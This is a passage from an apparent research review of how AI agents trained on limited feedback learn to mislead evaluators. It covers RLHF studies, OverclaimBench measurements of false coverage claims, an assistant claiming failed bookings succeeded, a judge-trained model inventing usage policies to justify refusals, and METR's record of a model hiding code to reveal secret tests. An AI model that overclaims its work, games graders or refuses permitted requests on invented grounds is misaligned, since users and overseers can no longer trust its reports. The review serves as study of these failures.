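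| 1 | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Hiding a product keeps the person from choosing one with a poor second number, but it may also remove the product with the best first number. The assistant should therefore hide two or three products if the person chooses reliably, but four if the person chooses at random, which effectively means the assistant makes the choice. If the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, hiding any product only makes the result worse.

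The paper's simulations, with 30,000 trials per setting, show the same pattern between these extremes. When the assistant saw two of its numbers and the person chose almost at random, hiding four products was best, even though the assistant had less information than the person. As the person became more reliable, hiding too many products did more harm. Hiding products helped more when the assistant had more private information. But the simulations don't account for people wondering why a product is missing, and the paper includes no experiments with real people.

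### Summarising and concealing

An ordinary summary usually counts as interference under the definition for single actions, because the agent could have sent the full log, which contains more information, without changing anything else. So withholding something isn't by itself evidence that an agent's goals differ from the user's.

The overestimation and underestimation errors better distinguish helpful summaries from inflating ones. A helpful summary leads the evaluator to roughly the value they would have assigned after reading and understanding the full record, while an inflating summary leads them to a higher value.

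Suppose an agent runs 200 tests on a fix and two fail, both in the payment code. The fix would have been worth 10 if every test had passed, but is now worth 2. If the agent reports "two payment tests failed", it leaves out 198 results, but the evaluator still correctly values the fix at 2. If it reports "198 tests passed", the report is also true, but the evaluator may think there is a 75% chance that the agent ran only 198 tests. They would then value the fix at 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, which is 6 too high. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats a report as misleading if the agent skipped required files and didn't disclose it, even if the agent never claimed to have read them all.

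Whether an omission is misleading also depends on the agent's policy. If an agent always lists its failures, an evaluator who knows this can read a report with no failures as good news. If it lists only minor failures, the same report may leave out a serious one. An auditor therefore can't tell from a report's wording alone whether it is misleading, and needs to compare many reports with the full records to see whether the agent leaves out bad news more often than good.

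The estimation errors don't always show whether the agent's influence helped or harmed the person. The false choice between computers raised overestimation but helped the person. The filtered CUDA list can instead cause underestimation, since a person who thinks one in four listed versions will work expects a return of 0.25 and gets 1.

The errors also measure only how accurately the evaluator values the work, and the evaluator may need to know more than that. If the agent reports "two tests failed" without mentioning the payment code, the evaluator may still correctly value the work at 2, but the user will take longer to find the problem. In an assistance game that includes the repair, this delay lowers the shared return, so the assistant has a reason to mention the payment code. An agent trained only on the evaluator's rating has no such reason, because the rating is the same either way.

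## Experiments that train language models on limited feedback

The failures described so far come from algebra, worked examples and a synthetic evaluator. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test with human evaluators. They trained two small language models with RLHF and paid people to judge the models' work from before and after training.

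### Three minutes to check an answer

In the question-answering task, the model gets a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a question with two possible answers. It picks an answer and argues for it. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's unit tests. Each problem has about 34 unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and checks the output.

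Wen and colleagues used cheaper substitutes for the evaluators to compute the rewards. For question answering, they trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

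Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, and they had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, and they had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know which model had produced an output. Each group judged both models on 250 questions.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
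|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators put no less effort into judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

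We can translate these figures into overestimation (wrong but approved) and underestimation (right but rejected). The two add up to the error rate, and overestimation minus underestimation equals approval minus correctness. With the Chatbot Arena reward, approval rose by 9.4 points, the error rate rose by 7.4 points and correctness fell by about 2 points, so overestimation rose by about 9.4 points and underestimation fell by about 2. If correctness stayed level in the other two cases, overestimation rose by about 11 points with the other reward model and 14 in programming. All three policies show deceptive inflation relative to the model they started from, but the theorem compares policies with the optimal policy, which is unknown here.

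The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training, but the evaluators found the trained model's fabrications more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

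### A reward that checks every test

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for correctness, using the answer key for question answering and the full set of unit tests for programming. They evaluated these models on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness increased, while evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose much less than under the original rewards.

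The programming half of this control probably comes closer than any other experiment discussed here to changing only what the evaluator sees. An automatic check supplied the reward in both runs, but it covered only the two simplest tests in the first run and all of the tests in the second. A program that passed those two and failed a harder one got full reward in the first run and none in the second. As the theory predicts, the narrower check produced more misleading programs. The control doesn't show what would happen if people supplied the reward after seeing more, because the human evaluators took part only after training.

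### Stories the reward model never saw

The question-answering results are weaker than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models received the question, both answers and the argument, but not the passage. The reward models could therefore score an argument on how it sounded but not on whether it was true.

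The policy also lacked information, because during training it received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it rated 86–88% of them as insufficient to determine the answer. A policy that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, and the starting model already scored about 52%. Correctness had almost no room to rise, so the model could gain mainly by arguing better.

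Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned step by step before answering. When both the policy and the reward model saw the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. That pattern therefore seems to have depended on more than the missing text.

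Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of the audit on the forum LessWrong. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people short of time can't check a long article either. They added that developers without a large laboratory's computing power often have to shorten texts. This is a reasonable way to model a hurried evaluator, but the original paper presented the setup as ordinary RLHF and didn't mention the missing passage. The experiment shows what happens when the reward model can't check the answer and the policy usually can't work it out, but not how often this happens in a well-built system.

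The audit did not refute other parts of the study. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, and the truncation they found in the programming experiment was milder. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit, and a cap on program length may have encouraged dense code. The control probably had the same limits. If so, the limits alone can't explain why training on two tests misled people more than training on all of them. The people who evaluated the answers did have the passage, but only three minutes to use it. They were therefore also persuaded by arguments that had earned high scores from a reward model without the passage.

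### Bookings that failed out of sight

Carroll, one of the auditors, doesn't doubt that training on approval can teach a model to deceive, and he had co-written a paper in which it did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an assistant that tries to book tickets with a tool that returns an error. The user doesn't see the tool call. A second language model simulated the users and gave the assistant a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the assistant on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated assistant, and repeated the process.

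The assistant started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training and behaved well at first. The simulated users tended to give it poor ratings when it admitted the error. Within a few rounds, it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. It also learned to continue as if it had never tried to book, and to question whether the trip was a good idea. Google Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also behaved worse after this kind of training.

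This closely matches the false report of "tests passed", because the ticket is still unbooked, whatever the assistant writes. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this lying by using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

Three other tasks in the study involved therapy, advice on risky actions and political questions. In the therapy task, the simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful habits and rewarded the model for providing it. When only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The users who wanted encouragement saw the whole reply and liked it, so showing them more of the model's actions would not have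 corrected their ratings.

The study's main weakness is that no real person gave feedback. The conversations were also only one or two turns long. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They blamed their training method and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiment didn't test that.

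In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) departed further from ordinary training by putting a model through a series of tasks with deliberately flawed rewards and giving it a private space to reason in. Among other things, the model altered a checklist to cover up unfinished work. According to Williams and colleagues, it tampered with the reward itself, a more severe step, only in very rare cases. The result shows that a model can carry such behaviour from one task to another, but the researchers chose rewards that would teach it to cheat, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary feedback has this effect.

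### Newer models and automated judges

Later studies have found misleading behaviour in newer models, though often for a different reason. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human evaluator with language models. The researchers trained smaller judges to imitate the scores of a large "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, then used the smaller judges to train other models on everyday requests.

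When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, their scores for the policies kept rising while the gold-standard judge's scores eventually fell. Judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that the gold-standard judge also rated highly. But Llama-3.1-8B earned these ratings by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. On a public creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, this model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models.

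These judges saw the entire reply, which was all there was to judge, but they lacked the competence to recognise a bad one. Liu and colleagues had even added a rule to the judges' instructions against outputs designed to win high scores, after seeing such outputs in early trials.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. In a set of marketplace tasks, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. This supports the general finding that approval can rise along with misleading language, but the comparison doesn't show whether ratings rose because evaluators lacked information or because they liked confident answers.

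Not every comparison finds an effect. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied models that pretend to comply with a harmful request but give a deliberately useless answer. Across six public models, those trained on preferences with DPO did this slightly less often than those trained only on example answers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Six models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Giving a deliberately useless answer also differs from hiding a failure, and nothing suggests that the preference data came from people who saw only part of what the model did.

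### What the graders lacked

The training experiments differ in what was wrong with the source of reward.

| Experiment | What the source of reward lacked | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, question answering | The passage | To argue more convincingly |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | The results of most tests | To pass simple tests with faulty programs |
| Williams and colleagues, bookings | The failed tool call | To claim success or discourage the booking |
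| Williams and colleagues, therapy | Nothing about the reply, but some users liked harmful advice | To encourage those users |
| Liu and colleagues | The competence to spot a bad reply | To invent policies and praise its own refusals |

The first three rows involve missing information, the case the theory describes. No row involves a shortage of time alone. The time limits in Wen and colleagues' study applied to the people who judged the finished models, not to the reward that trained them.

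*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests how an agent's stated reasoning affects AI judges. The researchers took 800 records of agents carrying out tasks on the web and rewrote only the stated reasoning, leaving the actions and their results unchanged. This raised the rate at which the judges passed failed attempts by up to 90%. Inventing signs of progress worked better than changing the style. The judges had the evidence they needed to reject these attempts, but they trusted the stated reasoning instead. The experiment shows that an agent could gain by writing such reasoning, but since it involves no training, it doesn't show that agents learn to do so.

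### The missing experiment

In the question-answering task, Chandna and colleagues tried only two of the four combinations of the policy's view and the reward model's view, and a better test would need to include the other two.

| | Reward model without the passage | Reward model with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with a shortened passage | Accuracy near chance | Not tested |
| Policy with the full passage | Not tested | Accuracy rose to 72% |

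The theory concerns the lower left cell, where the agent knows what happened and the evaluator doesn't. A policy that can find the right answer might still ignore it, because the reward model can't check whether the answer is right. But true arguments may be easier to make convincing than false ones, in which case rewarding persuasion would also reward accuracy.

A controlled experiment on agents would train several copies of one model on the same tasks with the same tools. Evaluators would see only the final report for one copy and the full log for another. To separate the three shortfalls, a third copy could have evaluators who see the full log but have little time, and a fourth could have evaluators with plenty of time but no expertise. The agent must be able to complete the tasks honestly at least sometimes, or it can learn little except how to persuade evaluators. The researchers would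 also need a measure of success that doesn't depend on the evaluators to calculate both estimation errors.

They should then have evaluators judge every trained agent's work under each kind of view. If the agent trained on final reports looks good in its reports and bad in its logs, while the agent trained on full logs looks the same in both, the restricted view probably caused the difference. Repeating each training run would show whether the difference exceeds ordinary variation between runs.

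### Little evidence of overjustification

There is much less evidence for overjustification than for deceptive inflation, and most of it concerns length. Wen and colleagues cite work by Kabir and colleagues (2023) that suggests people approve of flawed answers when the answers are verbose. They also cite Singhal and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The model learned to write longer, lower-quality answers.

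Establishing overjustification requires showing that extra length corrected unwarranted doubts, not just that people preferred longer answers. If a long answer makes people approve of mistakes, it raises overestimation instead. Quality fell in Singhal and colleagues' case, but that alone doesn't show that the length corrected such doubts. None of the training experiments above measures whether an agent runs needless checks or writes overlong reports to prove that it did the work.

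The figures from Wen and colleagues are mixed. With the Chatbot Arena reward, underestimation and correctness both fell by about 2 points. This technically meets the definition relative to the starting model, but a change this small on 250 questions could easily be chance. With the other reward model, if correctness stayed level, underestimation rose by about 5 points, so evaluators rejected more right answers.

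Their control gives better evidence that the incentive exists. The model trained on the answer key learned to choose correct answers but was not rewarded for explaining them well, and its weak explanations often left evaluators unsure. Training on the evaluators' approval would have rewarded it for removing those doubts. Better explanations would usually be worth having, though, and they count as overjustification only if their drawbacks outweigh their benefits. An experiment could test this by subtracting a penalty for evaluators' reading time from the true return.

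### Graders that aren't people

These problems might matter less if developers no longer relied on human judgment. Checking a mathematical answer with a program, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about what a log leaves out. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, describes leading models as trained with a mix of rewards for mathematics, code, safety and other goals, and Lambert also describes a shift toward many more goals than the original RLHF had.

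An automatic reward can also reflect only part of what an agent did. The equation J_obs = J + Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ holds for any score used in place of the true return, whether or not the score comes from a person's beliefs. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward came from a narrow automatic check. When Li and colleagues trained agents to answer search questions, plain reinforcement learning raised the use of a forbidden source of answers from under 1% to nearly 100%.

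A correct program passes every sound automatic test, so an incomplete set of such tests can overrate a program but never underrate it. Training on these tests can therefore produce deceptive inflation but not overjustification, because there is no underestimation for the model to reduce. This may be one reason overjustification is hard to find in models trained on checkable outcomes, though tests that wrongly reject correct work would cause underestimation.

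Developers often can't write a complete check for longer agent tasks, so they use another language model as the judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) explains that developers now evaluate agents at too large a scale for people to grade every trajectory. It identifies an automated judge's most damaging mistake as passing a failed attempt because the agent's narration makes it sound successful. Wrongly failing a good attempt may only lead to a retry.

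Even a small amount of human feedback can matter when it is combined with other rewards. Xu shows that when two actions are almost equally good under a reward, a tiny change to the reward can switch the best policy from one to the other. Suppose tests score an agent's code but not its report. An honest report and a false one would get the same test score, so any weight on a user's approval determines which report earns more reward. Developers can make these switches less abrupt by adding a term that rewards the policy for varying its choices, but Xu's analysis shows that this reduces performance somewhat.

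User approval still shapes some commercial systems. Cursor's coding agent learns partly from whether customers keep its edits, and the theory fits that part of its training well. The theory applies less well to the best-known recent failure, in which an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. Lambert describes the model validating a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. The user could read the whole reply, so the problem was the reply's content rather than an omission.

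None of these studies shows what graders see when a leading laboratory trains its 2026 models. Graders might receive the whole trajectory, only the final report, or only a test result, and one training run could include all three. A laboratory could answer this question for its own models by listing each source of reward and the parts of the trajectory that source receives.

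## How accurately deployed agents report their own work

When users read only an agent's final report, the report is all they observe of its work. Researchers who have the record of the agent's commands and outputs can check the report against that record. In September 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* checked reports from twelve models this way, using a new set of tests called OverclaimBench.

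### Five reviews, 1,140 runs

In each test, an agent must review a folder of files and write a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in each folder, such as a fraud alarm whose automatic response is switched off.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Security review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 4 |
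| Check of a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

The tasks are long but feasible. Every folder fits in each proprietary model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The prompts did not pressure the agents to lie, and they included a request to explain how the agent had scoped its review. Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the audit, the infrastructure review and the release check.

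The researchers measured coverage from the agents' tool calls. A file counted as touched if a tool's output included at least one line that appears in no other file. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each incomplete review by comparing its report with the list of untouched files. It labelled the report an explicit overclaim if the agent said it had read files it never touched, an omission if the agent did not mention the gap, and an admission if the agent disclosed it. The researchers call overclaims and omissions misleading.

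Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those runs they falsely claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Both kinds of report were misleading, and together they made up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or 54.6% of all runs.

| Model | Runs with an untouched file | Misleading, among those | Misleading, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
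| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 65% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 67% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75% | 40% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 76% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 82% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 83% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 85% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 95% | 56% |
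| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 96% | 75% |

The models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 made only 8 explicit false claims in 100 runs but left the gap out of its report in 54. Sonnet 5 made 48 false claims. In one proof review, it opened a single file but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Opus 5 reported honestly in another run on the same task, saying that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the unread ones were the main gap in its review.

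When an agent told these users that it had reviewed every file, the claim was more likely to be false than true. Agents touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if every agent with full coverage had said so, 366 of the 775 claims (47%) would have been true.

### What the reviews missed

Agents that explicitly overclaimed their coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, those that didn't mention the gaps in their coverage missed 42.0%, and those that touched every file missed 32.4%. The misses come from not reading, whatever the agent claims in its report. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the lines needed to identify them, and 1.8% otherwise.

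Agents that admitted a gap missed even more of the defects, 76.8%, probably in part because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. The ratio of 1.8 also pools all five tasks, so part of it may reflect differences between tasks. But unlike a false claim of full coverage, an admission gives the user a reason to look again for defects the review may have missed. In one security audit, Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files, claimed to have read the full source code, and missed all four defects.

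### What counts as an overclaim

Under the benchmark's criterion, an agent overclaims if its own record contradicts what it says it did. The claim "I read all 240 files" can be checked against the list of files the agent opened, without deciding whether the agent meant to mislead anyone or noticed the gap. In *MCAIR*, a method for detecting false completion reports from a model's internal states, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise treat such reports as a mismatch, not as proof of intent.

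The criterion also doesn't take into account the quality of the work. An agent that finds every defect after opening half the files still overclaims if it says it opened them all. This makes the results easier to verify, but they don't measure the overestimation error, because that depends on how valuable the work is to the user.

The measure of coverage is lenient because it counts a run as complete if the agent touched every file, even if it skipped many of the lines. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one such run, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all, but it had read only 57% of the lines. The benchmark therefore probably understates how often agents exaggerate their reading. The omission category is more debatable, because a targeted search can be a sensible way to review code, and an agent's failure to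 list what it skipped might be an oversight. That excuse is weaker here because the prompt included a request for the scope of the review.

To test the judge's consistency, the researchers had it label each incomplete run eight times. It gave the same label all eight times for 91.1% of these runs, and most of its disagreements were between overclaims and omissions, both of which count as misleading. The judge is therefore consistent, but this test would not reveal mistakes it makes every time.

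The tasks may limit the results more than the judge does. The researchers developed them mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They also made the folders large and complicated, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. The rates therefore apply to demanding reviews and don't measure the share of everyday reports that are false.

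### Reviews with sub-agents

In another 1,200 runs, the researchers told three Claude and three GPT models either to hand substantial parts of the review to sub-agents or to do everything themselves.

| | Sub-agents prohibited | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
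| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading, among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The researchers conclude that sub-agents increase coverage but don't improve honesty. The last row may matter more to the user, since misleading reports fell by about a third overall. They fell because agents that delegated completed many more of their reviews.

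Among incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose with delegation mainly for the Claude models, from 65% to 88%, while the GPT models were already at 95%. The comparison is hard to interpret because delegation changed which reviews remained incomplete, and those may be harder to report accurately. An agent that delegates also relies on its sub-agents' reports, so it may repeat a false claim without evidence against it. Explicit false claims fell from 60.5% to 50.3% of incomplete reviews, so the overall increase came from omissions.

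### Complaints and real coding sessions

OverclaimBench shows what agents do on five chosen tasks. Three studies of real use also find misreporting, but they count different things.

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. They sorted the resulting 6,623 complaints into 23 categories. Misreported actions accounted for 679 complaints (10.3%). For example, one user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that file as updated.

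*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions that developers had made public. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its work, usually by claiming success too early.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled sessions, whether or not the user had complained, from SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues had used. They checked 435 work reports against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports.

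| Study | What it sampled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench | Runs on five demanding reviews | 54.6% of runs misleading |
| Mittal and colleagues | Complaints on Reddit | 10.3% about misreported actions |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes in which a developer objected | 22.58% involved misreporting |
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports from public sessions | 37.24% had a false or unsupported claim |

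These percentages have different denominators, so they can't show whether agents misreport more often in one setting than another. A share of complaints can rise without any increase in misreporting. If Tang and colleagues' sessions had contained half as many episodes of every other kind, the share involving misreporting would have been 37% instead of 23%. Something similar may have happened from February 2025 to April 2026, when the overall rate of problems per user message fell while the share involving misreporting rose.

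Studies based on complaints also miss false reports that users believe, because people don't complain about a report they think is true. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, who considered the more severe failures harder to notice. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many of the surveyed users had experienced it. The researchers therefore use Reddit to identify kinds of failure, and say that it doesn't show how common each one is.

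Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring how often reports are inaccurate, but they counted a report as inaccurate if it contained even one false claim, and reports averaged about six checkable claims. The developers had also chosen to log their sessions publicly, so they may not represent other users. Yang and colleagues decline to treat their 37.24% figure as an estimate for the whole collection.

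The false claims in these sessions are often about results, not actions. In one case, an agent tried to fix a database by adding code to create its missing tables, and said the tables would now exist. After restarting the server, the user got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the user challenged it, and found that the code discarded every instruction to create a table. The agent had changed the code, so OverclaimBench's test of whether it did the work it reported would not catch this mistake.

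### What developers report

Developers also describe the problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic's 2026 cards for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 include scores for "false completion claims". In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

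A system card's overall risk rating doesn't measure how reliable a model's reports are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes the model's alignment risk as very low, yet the model gave misleading reports in 62 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 describes that model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. OverclaimBench's agents received no such instructions, so this finding doesn't show how often Mythos 5.1 would overclaim on its own.

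OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, an earlier model, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. The training may still have helped, but we can't check without a version of GPT-5.6 that didn't receive it. The models may also have learned to admit that a task is impossible but not that they stopped early.

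### Why agents overclaim

We would expect deceptive inflation to produce overclaiming. If evaluators see only the report and rate "I read all 240 files" above "I read 74 of them", training rewards the stronger claim whether or not it is true. But OverclaimBench tested finished models, without measuring how evaluators would rate their reports or comparing the models with a reference policy, so it can't show that training caused the false claims. Error, lost context and imitation of human writing could also produce them.

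If agents were making mistakes, we would expect them to understate their work sometimes. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, provides a small test. Nine final reports were inconsistent with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure were inconsistent with it. If mistakes were equally likely in both directions, the chance of all nine overstating the work would be 1 in 512. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because agents probably claim completion more often than failure and so have more opportunities to overstate. The complaint studies can't settle whether agents also understate their work, since few users complain when an agent has done more than it reported.

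The size of the false claims is stronger evidence that they are not simple mistakes. An agent that loses count might report reading 240 files after opening 235, but Sonnet 5 reported 240 after opening one. On OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

Mistakes explain some false reports. Yang and colleagues classified 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had admitted after a user challenged them. Most (69.3%) overstated success, but others were miscounts, faulty technical explanations or results credited to the wrong version of the software. In one case, an agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14. OverclaimBench also found models that read a defective proof, restated the faulty step correctly and then certified that they had checked every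 line. It suggests that the models may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one they were given.

Agents might also make some of the overclaims in the larger reviews because they lose track of what they have read. But Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in the security audit after opening 41 files, and that audit contains only about 17,000 tokens, or 3.5% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of all their episodes to lost context, though they couldn't identify a cause in 48% of the episodes that involved misreporting. A more direct test would be to give agents a list of the files they had opened, just before they write their reports. If most overclaims then disappeared, lost context would be a likely explanation.

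Imitation is harder to rule out. People seldom finish a review by listing the files they didn't read, so a model trained on human writing might learn to end with a confident summary regardless of what it did. This would explain why the claims err in one direction and depend so little on coverage, but it doesn't easily explain why models differ so much. Among the four open-weight models, which all ran in Claude Code, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 65% to 85%. These models learned from different text as well as different feedback, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

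OverclaimBench proposes another explanation, in which training on outcomes matters but no evaluator is fooled. Suppose the training tasks were so short that the model always finished them. Its claims of completion would have been true, and evaluators would have been right to reward them. But the model could still have learned to claim completion without checking, and the problem would appear only when users gave it longer tasks. In that case, J_obs and J would agree during training, and showing evaluators the full record of the same tasks would not have prevented the problem.

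Better evidence about what agents know would separate some of these explanations. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a false report from one that conflicts with the model's own judgment at the time of writing. A log can show only that a report is false. If the model's original reasoning said "I have opened one file" just before it claimed to have read 240, that would count strongly against plain error and lost context. Without such a conflict, deceptive inflation would still be possible, because it doesn't depend on what the agent knows.

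A laboratory could identify the role of training by running OverclaimBench on versions of one model saved at different stages. If the model often overclaimed before it received any feedback on its work, that would suggest imitation. If the rate rose when graders saw only final reports, but not when they saw full records of the same tasks, that would be strong evidence of deceptive inflation. A similar rise in both cases would suggest that the model had learned a habit from tasks it could always finish, or that the graders with full records weren't checking them.

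## Whether the failures grow with longer and more autonomous tasks

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Understanding AI gives METR's figures for software tasks as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

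METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but could not get a reliable figure for it because the model cheated so often. It exploited bugs in the evaluation or used methods the task ruled out. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the task's secret tests.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
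| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

A grader who saw only the test scores would have credited the model with the last figure. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its long tasks, which implies that the model cheated on every attempt at them.

Other models also cheat on long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes METR research in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at a programming task once the task was hard enough. But long tasks also tend to be hard, so these figures don't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Cheating also differs from misreporting, since an agent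 can cheat without hiding it from anyone who reads the log.

### Why hiding could pay more in longer tasks

Suppose a reviewer checks k of an agent's n steps, chosen at random, and the agent could hide a failure in one step. (This calculation and those that follow are illustrations with invented numbers, except where a study is named.) Hiding the failure earns the agent an extra reward of g, and being caught costs it c. The reviewer catches it with probability k/n, so hiding pays on average if

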